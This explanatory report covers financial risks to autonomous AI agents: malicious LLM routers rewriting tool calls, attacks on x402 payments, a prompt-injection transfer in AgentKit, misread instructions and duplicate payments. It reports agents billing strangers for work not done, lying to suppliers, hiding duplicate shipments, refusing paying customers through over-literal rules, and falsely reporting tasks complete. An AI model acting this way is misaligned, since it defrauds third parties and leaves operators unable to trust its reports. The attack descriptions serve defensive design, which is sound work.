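Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that offers several companies' models through one connection. Operators use routers to save money, or to switch models when one is unavailable. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the agent's program sends its request to the router, which picks an account with a model provider, forwards the request and passes the reply back. Encryption protects the data on its way to and from the router, but the router itself handles everything in plain text.

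A hostile router can change a tool call after the model has written it. If the model writes a call to pay $0.10 to a weather service, the router can replace the service's address with its own and leave the rest unchanged. The program receives a valid request, makes the payment, and logs the altered address as the one the model wrote.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for this behaviour in 428 routers. They bought access to 28 from online shops and found 400 free ones in public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a close reading of the full study, sets out the method:

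1. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do no real damage.
2. They gave the agent a random selection of programming tasks, and ran every tool call that came back.
3. They watched for unexpected network connections, changed files and unusual processes.
4. A separate AI agent reviewed anything suspicious and classed it as benign, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

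They also let the routers see planted passwords for Amazon's cloud service and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, to find out whether anyone would use them.

Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into tool calls. With 17 free routers, someone used the planted cloud passwords, and one router emptied the planted wallet, which held less than $50. Only one of the 28 paid routers inserted malicious code, so the true rate for paid services could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and did not cover routers that large companies run privately.

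Widely repeated figures for this study are more alarming than its findings. MetaTrader's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge* reproduces a social media post of 10 April 2026 in which Chaofan Shou, one of the researchers, said that 26 routers were injecting malicious tool calls and stealing credentials. That number seems to be the sum of the nine routers that changed tool calls and the 17 linked to stolen passwords, so it is wrong to say that 26 of the 428 injected tool calls. The post also says that one router drained $500,000 from a client's wallet. It gives no evidence for this claim, and the only loss the study documents is from the researchers' own wallet.

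Two of the nine routers hid what they were doing. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was running without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go. An operator who tested either router briefly, while watching, could easily have concluded it was safe.

Even an honest router may forward requests to another router that the operator has never heard of. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon began passing through them. The decoys exposed 440 coding sessions, 401 of which were running tool calls without human approval.

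Operators' defences help, but a careful attacker can get around them. The researchers built a gate that allowed downloads only from approved sites and packages. In their tests, it blocked every simple attack and wrongly stopped 1% of harmless commands, but it blocked none of the attacks that hid malicious code in an approved source. A filter for unusual tool calls caught 89% of simple attacks but only about half of the disguised ones. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. At that rate, it would flag 134 of the data-buying agent's payments a day.

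A follow-up study, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), tested having another model review the tool calls over a connection that bypassed the router. Results varied greatly between the four reviewing models, and the study found that neither of the two defences it tested was robust enough.

Model providers could solve the problem of altered calls by signing their models' output, which would let the agent's program detect any change. *Your Agent Is Mine* found no major provider that does this. Until one does, connecting directly to the provider is the safest choice, though it means giving up any discount and automatic switching between models.

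Running a router in-house also removes the unknown third party, but the router still needs maintenance. LiteLLM, a popular router that companies run themselves, had a flaw that let any authenticated user make it send its provider keys to a destination of their choice. The flaw was fixed in August 2026.

### Payments that buy nothing

In an x402 purchase the agent sends a signed payment and expects data in return. Li and colleagues tested what can go wrong between the two. They sent over 25,000 payment requests across 48 configurations, on simulated blockchains and a public test network, and examined three software kits and four live services. The services were public, but they also ran on a test network, so nobody lost real money. Of the five attacks they describe, three cost the seller and two cost the buyer:

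| Attack | What goes wrong | Who loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | The server sends the data before the payment is final, and the payment then disappears | Seller | Up to 5.18% of payments, assuming a 5% chance that the blockchain drops a transfer |
| Stolen authorisation | Someone else submits the signed payment first | Buyer | The buyer paid and the server refused the request |
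| Replay | A buyer sends the same payment repeatedly | Seller | 248 deliveries for one payment |
| Leaky cache | An intermediary stores the paid data and gives it to others | Seller | All 1,000 unpaid requests succeeded in one set-up |
| Manipulated selection | A misleading listing or several fake sellers attract the agent | Buyer, and honest sellers who lose the sale | Up to 71.8% of selections |

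A stolen authorisation is the most direct threat to a buyer. Anyone who sees the agent's signed payment can submit it to the blockchain, because the contract does not check who is submitting it. The payment goes through, but each authorisation works only once, so the facilitator's attempt to submit it fails. The server then treats the payment as failed and requests money again. In the live test, the buyer paid 0.0001 of a test dollar and got code 402 (payment required) instead of the data.

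An outsider gains little from this, because the signature fixes the recipient, so the money still goes to the seller. A dishonest seller could gain by submitting the payment itself and then pretending that it had failed. The agent might take this for a technical fault and pay again. Before signing another payment, the agent's code should check on the blockchain whether someone has already used the first one.

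*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also concentrates on sellers' losses, and reports several more ways for dishonest buyers to get paid services for free or too cheaply. One of them also matters to honest buyers, because an x402 signature covers the seller, the amount and the expiry time, but not the item. If a seller sends the wrong dataset, the signature proves that the agent paid, but not what it ordered. The operator would need a saved copy of the request and the reply to show that.

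Neither study measured how often sellers take payment without delivering what they sold. Li and colleagues did not study fully malicious sellers, but suggested that buyers would probably need payment receipts or their own blockchain checks to guard against them. These would show that a payment had arrived, but the seller could still send an empty file, last month's prices or random numbers. If a seller with a quarter of the data-buying agent's business did this, the agent would lose $50 a day.

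V12 found a flaw that would have let a dishonest seller take far more. By default, the x402 software for buyers accepted the first payment option a server offered, with no limit on the amount. If the operator had set no limit either, a seller could have taken the whole $5,000 for one weather data request. Antipov reports that nobody has confirmed a theft through the flaw, and that versions released in August 2026 accept only recognised dollar stablecoins and limit each payment to $1. Even with that limit, the agent would empty its wallet in two and a half days if every payment were $1.

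*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial services that resell access to AI models and make deceptive claims about which model the customer gets. Because a cheaper model also returns fluent text, a buyer could pay for the better one for months without noticing. Of 12 of the resellers in the study, 11 collected payment through an individual's account and one through a company's, so a dissatisfied customer might struggle even to find out whom to complain to.

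A fake service can also steal more than its fee by obtaining a wallet's private key, which gives full control of the money. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) describes a person who lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency in November 2024 after asking ChatGPT for help with a trading program. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the private key to a fraudulent API, and the wallet was empty within 30 minutes of the user running the code. The user had gone through several rounds of debugging with ChatGPT without noticing the problem. An unattended agent that writes and runs its own code could make the same mistake with nobody reading the code.

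### The AgentKit disclosure

The damage a bad tool or instruction can do depends on what else the agent can do. In February 2026 the security researcher x402warden reported such a problem in AgentKit, Coinbase's toolkit for building agents with cryptocurrency wallets. x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the fullest account. AgentKit let the model transfer money, approve other addresses to withdraw tokens, and use SSH, a way of controlling another computer. In the set-up the researcher tested, AgentKit carried out sensitive actions as soon as the model chose them, without asking a person to confirm.

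The researcher built an agent based on Coinbase's quick-start example, using the small model GPT-4o mini, and sent it a message demanding an immediate transfer to a particular address. The agent sent 0.00005 ETH on a test network, where tokens have no real value. Coinbase confirmed the problem, rated it Medium severity and paid a $2,000 reward.

x402warden argues that this rating is too low, because an attacker could do much more than make one transfer. A token approval with no limit, for example, lets someone keep withdrawing money after the conversation is over, and SSH access could spread the attack to other systems. This is a reasonable argument about the possible damage. But the test message came in as a direct request from the user, so the experiment did not show how often a hostile web page or seller could cause the same transfer. The disclosure doesn't give Coinbase's reasons for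 the rating. Another version of the post, x402warden's *Prompt Injection in Agentic Payment Frameworks* (2026), mentions that the vendor paid a reward but leaves out Coinbase's name, the amount and the severity rating.

The researcher mainly recommends having a person confirm every financial action, but the operator of an unattended agent has already decided not to do that. That operator needs to remove the dangerous tools instead. The data-buying agent has to pay for API calls, but it doesn't need tools that approve withdrawals or control other computers.

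### Vetting a tool or seller

The operator should start vetting a seller before the agent can spend anything, by finding out who runs the service, getting its web address from a source other than the listing, and looking for a company that would answer a complaint. For a service that costs ten cents a call, these checks may take more of a person's time than the purchases are worth, so it makes sense to use a few sellers regularly instead of letting the agent find a new one each time. The checks won't reveal whether a registered company delivers poor data.

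An operator can prevent a tool from changing without their knowledge by installing a particular version, keeping a copy of its description, and reviewing both before accepting an update. Reviewing every update takes time, and staying on an old version can preserve its flaws. The x402 developers released their August fixes without a security warning, so an operator who waited for one would still be using software with no limit on payments. Keeping to one version also doesn't work for a service that runs on the seller's computers, because the seller can change it at any moment.

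The agent should have as few tools and permissions as its job allows. In another small experiment in *Beyond Plain MCP*, injected text succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs with one set-up and in none with another that offered the model only about 2.4 tools on average. The second set-up did better largely because the tools the attacker wanted were usually unavailable. The wallet's private key should also stay in separate signing code, where the model cannot read it or send it to anyone. Restricting payees helps too. In Ghosh's wallet experiment, an allowlist blocked the fake-bridge payment that both Claude models had proposed. With these restrictions, a person must step in whenever the agent needs a new tool or seller, and an approved seller can still send bad data.

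A small trial purchase shows whether a seller delivers at all. It should come from a separate wallet holding only a few dollars, in case the seller tries to take everything. One purchase is unlikely to expose a seller that cheats only occasionally. If 5% of a seller's deliveries are bad, the chance of missing the problem is 36% with 20 trial purchases ($2 in total) and about 5% with 60 ($6 in total). A seller can also behave well until the trial is over, as one of the hostile routers did. At 500 purchases a day, a seller that waited for 50 purchases before cheating would begin to cheat in less than two and a half hours.

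The agent's code should check every delivery and not pay a seller again until its last delivery has passed. Simple checks cost almost nothing. The code can confirm that the file isn't empty, has the right columns and dates, covers the right place, and isn't a copy of the previous one. A seller that sends nothing then gets only one payment of $0.10, but it could collect $50 if the operator checked only at the end of each day.

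These checks will not catch false data that looks right. To find it, the agent could buy the same data from a second seller for a random 5% of its purchases, which would cost about $10 a day. This fails if both sellers use the same bad source, and if their data differs, the agent still can't tell from the difference which one is wrong.

Escrow may let the buyer get the money back if someone notices a bad delivery before the seller collects the payment. It may add fees and delay, and few sellers offer it. An escrow contract also can't check whether a dataset is any good. Bitquery counted payments through the escrow contract on Base and found that almost none were cancelled or refunded, which could mean that nearly all the sellers delivered or that few buyers checked. A proposed protocol called A402 would use secure hardware to tie payment more closely to the service. For ten-cent purchases,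 checking each delivery before paying again is cheaper than escrow and limits the loss almost as well. Escrow could be worth the trouble for a larger purchase, such as a $40 data licence.

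## Misread instructions and lost records

An agent can lose money even when every seller is honest and every tool works, because the operator's instructions were flawed or the agent has wrong information about its own account. The operator has authorised these payments, so there is no fraud for checks to detect, and it may be unclear who pays for a purchase that the operator allowed but didn't want.

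### How an instruction goes wrong

Suppose the operator tells the data-buying agent to "keep our price data fresh" for 50 products. This could go wrong in four ways:

- **The instruction is ambiguous.** "Fresh" could mean updated every hour or every minute. At $0.10 per price, hourly updates cost $120 a day. Updates every minute would cost $7,200 a day, which is more than the wallet holds.
- **A literal reading defeats the purpose.** The agent buys new files all weekend, when the prices don't change, because a file from Friday is no longer fresh.
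- **A limit is missing because the operator thought it was obvious.** If the seller starts charging $5 per price, nothing in the instruction rules out paying it.
- **The agent has a false belief about its account.** If it has lost the record of this morning's purchases, it may make them again.

Each of these has happened in trials with real businesses. In 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, helped Anthropic put a model in charge of a small office shop. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the model's instructions, which said that the shop could store about 30 of each product and that orders should not be "excessively larger than this". Code can't check a word like "excessively", even though an order of 300 clearly breaks the rule and an order of 40 might not.

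In late 2026, Andon Labs had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra run several online businesses. One rule, meant to protect customers, required that they receive their products within 24 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model applied this rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, including in one case where a Santa actor was available in time.

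In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. The instruction didn't include a rule against billing for work the agent hadn't done, which few operators would think to add. When email providers blocked messages from the agent running Qwen 3.8, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The lab cancelled the invoices immediately.

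In the same trial, the agents earned nothing and spent about $360 on transactions, while the lab paid about $2,800 for calls to the models. A limit on the wallets would not have applied to most of the loss.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer, February 2026

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, worth about $450,000 on paper, to a stranger who had asked for about $320.

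Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent and given it a wallet containing $50,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the agent's goal was to become a millionaire and that Pash told it to make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged from it online.

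Pash, writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, describes what happened next:

1. A tool call with a name longer than 200 characters got into the agent's transcript. The model provider rejected any request containing it, so the session would no longer load, and the agent did nothing for over six hours.
2. The agent's software, OpenClaw, normally summarises a transcript when it gets too long, and first prompts the model to save important facts to disk. The crash came before either step. When Pash tried to start the summary by hand, he got the same error, because summarising also needs a working call to the model.
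3. Pash started a new session. The files describing the agent's personality, tools and long-term notes were on disk and survived. The agent had never written down that it already owned 52 million tokens.
4. He told the agent to read its old conversations. It recovered the habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but not its balance. Pash told it to carry on as before.
5. A stranger asked for 4 SOL, another cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token to send.
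6. It checked its balance only after the purchase, saw 52 million tokens, and took them all to be the ones it had just bought. It sent everything.

At the paper value, $300 would have bought roughly 35,000 tokens, so the agent was off by a factor of about 1,500. If it had checked its balance before buying as well as after, it could have subtracted one from the other to get the right number.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, a machine-written entry in its incident database, instead says that the agent misinterpreted the request for a donation. Pash's account fits the facts better than another possible explanation, a misplaced decimal point, because the agent sent exactly what was in the wallet, which a decimal error would be unlikely to produce. He could also see the agent's logs, although this is still one person's account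 of his own software.

The loss is hard to value. SolanaFloor, which values the tokens at $441,000, says the recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes, reportedly for around $40,000. There were probably too few buyers for such a large sale, and Pash would have had the same problem selling them. The publicity then pushed the token's price above its earlier level and generated trading fees for the agent, whose wallet reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. An operator whose agent buys weather data can't expect publicity to make up for a mistake in this way.

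Pash put $50,000 into the wallet, but the tokens that strangers added were worth about nine times as much, so an operator can't assume the agent can lose only what they deposit. A cap on each transfer, enforced outside the model, would have stopped this one regardless of the agent's reasoning.

### Shops and cafés run by models

An agent can lose track of its account even without a crash, because its program continually drops older text from the context. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge with a budget of $21,000. The instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly, and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona spent more than $16,000 and took in $5,700 in under a month. Its orders included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000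 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent forgot its past orders once they dropped out of its context. That could explain the repeated orders, but not the tomatoes, which were a bad purchase even the first time. Some of the early spending also went on setting up the café, but Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café was still losing money in November. Customers made fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the takings. In September, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that an AI-run shop in that city was also losing money.

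Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the office shop, the best-documented trial. The first phase is now dated because it used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. Anthropic reported that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, offered metal cubes below cost because it hadn't looked up what they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

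Claudius also repeated mistakes it had agreed to stop making. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. So when an operator corrects an agent in conversation, the correction may not last.

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Its records always showed what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required procedures one of the most effective changes, but it changed the model, tools and instructions at the same time, so it's not possible to tell from the trial how much each one helped.

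The improved agent was still easy to talk into bad deals. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions months in advance, and Claudius was ready to sign until another employee explained that US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic had given Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Some nights the two agents talked for hours about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model, and Anthropic concluded that they had many of the same blind spots. An operator who wants a second model to review purchases should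 expect it to share some of the first model's blind spots.

Claudius could not pay for anything itself because Anthropic left out a payment interface so that a person would always check purchases. The trial therefore shows how often a model's commercial judgement failed, but not how much money an unattended agent would have lost from those failures.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates the same kind of business. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, order stock and set prices. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far too many for the model to remember without notes.

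These are average results for some of the main models:

| Model | Reported | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Just over $8,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | Just under $5,500 |

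Futurism's February figures are already out of date. The best score nearly doubled in about seven months, and the leading models now work at a steady rate through the whole year instead of deteriorating. They also get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. They could still improve a lot. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

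A newer model isn't always a better buyer. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5.2 recognised the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were part of it. The model also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. If its suspicions made it cautious, the score may be a poor guide to how it would spend real money.

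Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) mentions in passing that models misremember prices "all the time". To separate lies from memory errors, the company counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made up the number.

The models still told many lies. Opus 5.5 made up a price history to get a better deal from a supplier, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Under their instructions, only the final bank balance counted. An operator who gives a similar instruction could end up owing suppliers money while the balance looks excellent.

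The newest models did worse with real money than in the simulation. In a trial that began on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for all 15 businesses. The average loss per business was $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, while Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. Faisal points out that the total loss of $2,742 leaves out the cost of running the models.

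The trial lasted only 77 hours, and most new businesses would lose money over that period. Inventing a business is also much harder than buying data from a list of sellers. But the ranking is a useful warning about instructions, because an agent told to make a profit can come first by doing almost nothing. If the data-buying agent's operator judged it only on how little it spent, it would score best by buying no data.

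### Writing an instruction that code can check

The operator can avoid many of these problems by replacing "keep our price data fresh" with rules that ordinary code can compare with each payment and with the agent's records. For the 50 products, the rules might be:

| Part | Rule | What the code checks before paying |
|---|---|---|
| Products | The 50 products on the attached list | The request names a product on the list |
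| Sources | Seller A, or seller B if A's last two deliveries failed their checks | The payee's address and the delivery record |
| Frequency | At most one price per product per hour | The time of the last purchase for that product |
| Price ceiling | $0.12 per price | The amount in the seller's quote |
| Stopping condition | Stop after three failed deliveries in a row, or on 31 March | The delivery record and the date |

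Together these rules allow at most 1,200 purchases a day, costing no more than $144. At the usual price of $0.10, 1,200 purchases would cost $120. The price ceiling would also block the $0.14 feed from the earlier false-fact example.

The code that enforces the spending rules has to sit between the model and the wallet, because the model can misread or lose rules that are only in its instructions. The instructions should still include the rules, so that the model doesn't waste time on purchases the code will refuse.

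The operator should also write down the purpose in a sentence, such as "we use these prices to set our own each hour". Code can't check purchases against that purpose, but the model can use it to point out when a rule no longer makes sense. If the shop closes at weekends, for example, the agent could suggest not buying prices then. It should be free to buy less than the rules allow, but never more.

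Precise rules can block purchases the operator would have approved. If seller A raises its price to $0.13 for a good reason, purchases stop and the data goes stale until the operator changes the ceiling. The instruction should require the agent to report the refusal and wait, rather than look for another way to get the data. For data that costs $120 a day, a few hours without updates will often be cheaper than a wrong guess, but an operator whose own prices depend on the data might prefer a higher ceiling.

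The end date helps because code is worst at judging whether anyone still needs the data. On 31 March the operator has to renew the instruction or let it lapse. Without a date, the agent could go on buying prices for months after the business had stopped using them.

The same method works for the office shop. The instruction "Do not make orders excessively larger than this" could become "stock on hand, plus stock on order, plus the new order must not exceed 30 units of each product". To enforce this, the code needs reliable records of what is already on order.

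### Keeping records outside the model

The agent's program should keep the balance and every obligation in a ledger on disk, and put a current summary in the model's context at each call. Obligations include subscriptions due for renewal, orders the agent has paid for but not received, and refunds it owes. An agent with $60 in its wallet can spend only $20 if a $40 licence renews tomorrow.

Ordinary code should write the ledger. The model can read it and keep separate notes, but those notes are not reliable enough to serve as accounts. During Project Vend, Claudius's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. In Vending-Bench, Grok 4.7's notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Either entry would be dangerous if the model relied on it in later sessions.

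For each purchase, the code should record the payee, amount and purpose in a ledger before it sends the money, then add the result. If the program crashes in between, the unfinished entry shows that a payment may have gone out. The ledger should also record any money or tokens that arrive and where they came from. If the operator didn't put them in the wallet, the agent shouldn't be able to spend them until a person has checked them.

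Pash mentions checking the balance before and after a transaction as one of the habits that protect people who build agents. If the data-buying agent has $3,200.00 and buys a price for $0.10, it should have $3,199.90 afterwards. If it doesn't, the code stops further payments. The check can't undo the payment that went wrong, but it can prevent the next one. In the Lobstar Wilde case, it would have shown how many tokens the agent had just bought, before the agent gave any away.

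A blockchain transfer may take a few seconds to change the balance, and several payments at once would make the comparison unreliable. The price rules allow 1,200 purchases a day, or one every 72 seconds on average, so the agent can usually finish checking one payment before starting the next. A faster agent would have to account for payments that haven't gone through yet.

After a crash, the agent should start with spending disabled. This goes further than Pash's advice, and his case shows why it is needed. He was there when the agent restarted, but he judged its recovery by whether it was behaving like itself. A restart could instead go like this:

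1. The payment code refuses all payments. The agent can read and plan, but not spend.
2. The code reads the balance from the blockchain and looks up any payment that the ledger shows as unfinished.
3. It compares the balance with the ledger, allowing for those payments.
4. It gives the model the current rules, balance, recent purchases and obligations.
5. The model states how much it has and what it plans to buy next, and the code checks both against the ledger and the rules.
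6. If everything matches, the code turns spending back on. If anything doesn't, spending stays off until a person has found out why.

At the same rate, a five-minute check would delay about four purchases, worth $0.40 in total. If it found a mismatch at the start of an eight-hour night, the agent would miss about 400 purchases, but the $40 would still be in the wallet. The same routine is also useful whenever the operator changes the model or the program clears the context, since either can cause the agent to lose information about its account.

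## Retry loops, duplicate payments and runaway bills

Any payment request can go unanswered, which leaves an unfinished entry in the ledger, as a crash can. An agent that tries again may pay twice. If it keeps trying, it can spend far more than that, and so can an agent that keeps working on a task with no clear end.

### What a timeout leaves unknown

A program usually waits a few seconds for a reply and then gives up, which programmers call a timeout. The payer then can't tell which of these has happened:

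- The request never arrived, so there was no charge.
- The charge went through, but the reply got lost.
- The request is still on its way, and the charge will go through later.

*Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, points out that reconnecting doesn't show whether the payment went through. An error message may not show this either, because a server can fail after taking the money. If the data-buying agent tries again, it does the right thing in the first case, but in the other two it pays $0.20 for data priced at $0.10.

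Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, recorded the same model handling a false payment error well in one run and badly in another. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to send $200 to each of eight coworkers in a simulated payment app. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent looked up its past payments, found the $200, and moved on to the other seven coworkers. In the other, it sent the money again without checking, so Alex got $400. The extra payment emptied the account, and the agent paid the last coworker with the user's card. The task's automatic grader passed both runs because it checked only who was paid and that each payment was $200.

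Across 16 models, agents mishandled errors like this in 49.7% of runs. That figure includes retries that the app refused or that did no harm, but in about 41% of the mishandled runs, something happened twice.

Checking whether an action went through before retrying it is a good habit, but the check often fails if the first request is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs that involved charges, emails and other actions. The six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs when a reply got lost, but in 56% when the original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. Typically, they checked, found nothing, and sent a second request before the first one took effect. When the network delivered a single request twice, the action was repeated in 74% of runs, because that produces no error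 for an agent to notice.

Li also proved that checking cannot always prevent a double payment. Suppose an agent always gets a failed payment through by trying again within *T* seconds, and the seller's records take *L* seconds to show a new payment. If the original request goes through more than *T* + *L* seconds after the timeout, the agent will pay twice. Waiting longer before checking therefore works only if the operator knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to exactly one action in 99% of runs, but when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

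### One key for each purchase

An idempotency key is a unique label on a payment request that lets the recipient recognise a repeat and charge only once. If the first request never arrived, the retry makes the payment. If it did, the recipient returns the original result. If the first request is still on its way, whichever copy arrives second has no effect.

Ordinary code should create the key and save it to disk before the first attempt. For one of the hourly price purchases from the earlier example, it could work like this:

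```
order = "product 17, 5 December, 14:00"    # set by the schedule, not the model
record = ledger.find(order)

if there is no record:
    record = {key: new_random_id(), payee: seller A, amount: $0.10,
              status: "pending", created: now}
    ledger.save(order, record)             # on disk, before the first attempt

if record.status is not "pending": stop
if the key could expire before the last attempt:
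    set status to "unresolved" and stop

for delay in [0 seconds, 30 seconds, 5 minutes]:
    wait(delay + a small random time)
    reply = pay(record.payee, record.amount, record.key)
    if reply confirms the payment: set status to "paid", return reply
    if reply is a permanent refusal: set status to "refused", stop

set status to "unresolved" and stop        # check the provider's records
```

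If the program crashes halfway through, it finds the record when it restarts and continues with the same key. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how an agent built with LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, can pay twice without this safeguard. A payment goes through, the program stops before recording it, and the restored agent pays again because no lasting key links the new request to the first.

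Keys also expire. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which it treats a repeat as a new request. The billing company Chargebee recognises a repeat for only 30 minutes, according to its own *Idempotent requests*. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) explains that the longest possible delay between attempts has to fit within the key's lifetime. The delays in the pseudocode add up to about five and a half minutes, which is short enough for either company. But if the program crashed and restarted eight hours later, a retry would still be safe with Stripe but could cause a second charge with Chargebee. Stripe advises customers who still have no result after 24 hours to stop retrying and find out what happened to the original request.

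In Li's tests, keys helped more than anything else. When every service accepted them, agents used them in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. But many real services don't accept keys, and an operator can't add that support from outside.

With x402, the signed authorisation serves much the same purpose for the buyer, because the agent's code can safely resend it. The authorisation also has an expiry time, which sets the known limit that checking needs. Once it has expired and the blockchain has had time to confirm any late transfer, the code can establish for certain whether it needs to sign a new payment.

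### When the model changes the request

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if the retry uses the same key. An ordinary program can resend a stored request exactly, but a model writes each request anew. It may make up a new key, reword the description or switch to another seller, and the recipient then treats the retry as a new purchase.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob, using a random reference number it generated. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent's program, which restores the state it saved before the transfer. The agent sends another $500 with a new reference number, and the bank accepts it. Bob can collect again by causing another crash.

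In the researchers' test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. They tested only one model, Qwen3-32B, so other models may make duplicate payments less often. Making the model less random doesn't fully prevent the problem, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change what it writes.

In Li's results, agents reused the original key in 432 retries of delayed requests, and none of these caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% caused a duplicate. In the remaining two retries, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both caused duplicates.

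One solution is to have code calculate the idempotency key, so the model doesn't have to remember it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the time period. However, the key changes if the model alters a detail or the retry falls in the next time period, and the payment could then go through twice.

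The pseudocode avoids this problem by identifying each order only by its product and scheduled hour. If the model then sends a request to buy the same price from seller B instead, the code finds the pending order and doesn't start another. The agent therefore can't switch sellers until the code has established what happened to the first payment.

The operator can't rely on the agent to report a double payment. In 90% of the runs where Li found a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

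### How retries multiply

Occasional duplicates cost little when each payment is ten cents. If 1% of the data-buying agent's 2,000 daily payments went through without a reply, and it paid again each time, it would lose $2 a day. A fault that never clears is much more expensive. Suppose a seller's server takes the $0.10 and always returns an error, and the agent's program makes a new payment every two seconds:

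1,800 payments an hour × $0.10 = $180 an hour

The agent normally spends about $8.33 an hour. It would lose $1,440 during an eight-hour night and empty a full $5,000 wallet in less than 28 hours.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make them. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its book on running large systems, describes three layers that each make up to four attempts. One request at the top can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls at the bottom. If the data-buying agent's loop, payment tool and network software were set up this way, and the seller charged for every call, a ten-cent purchase could cost $6.40.

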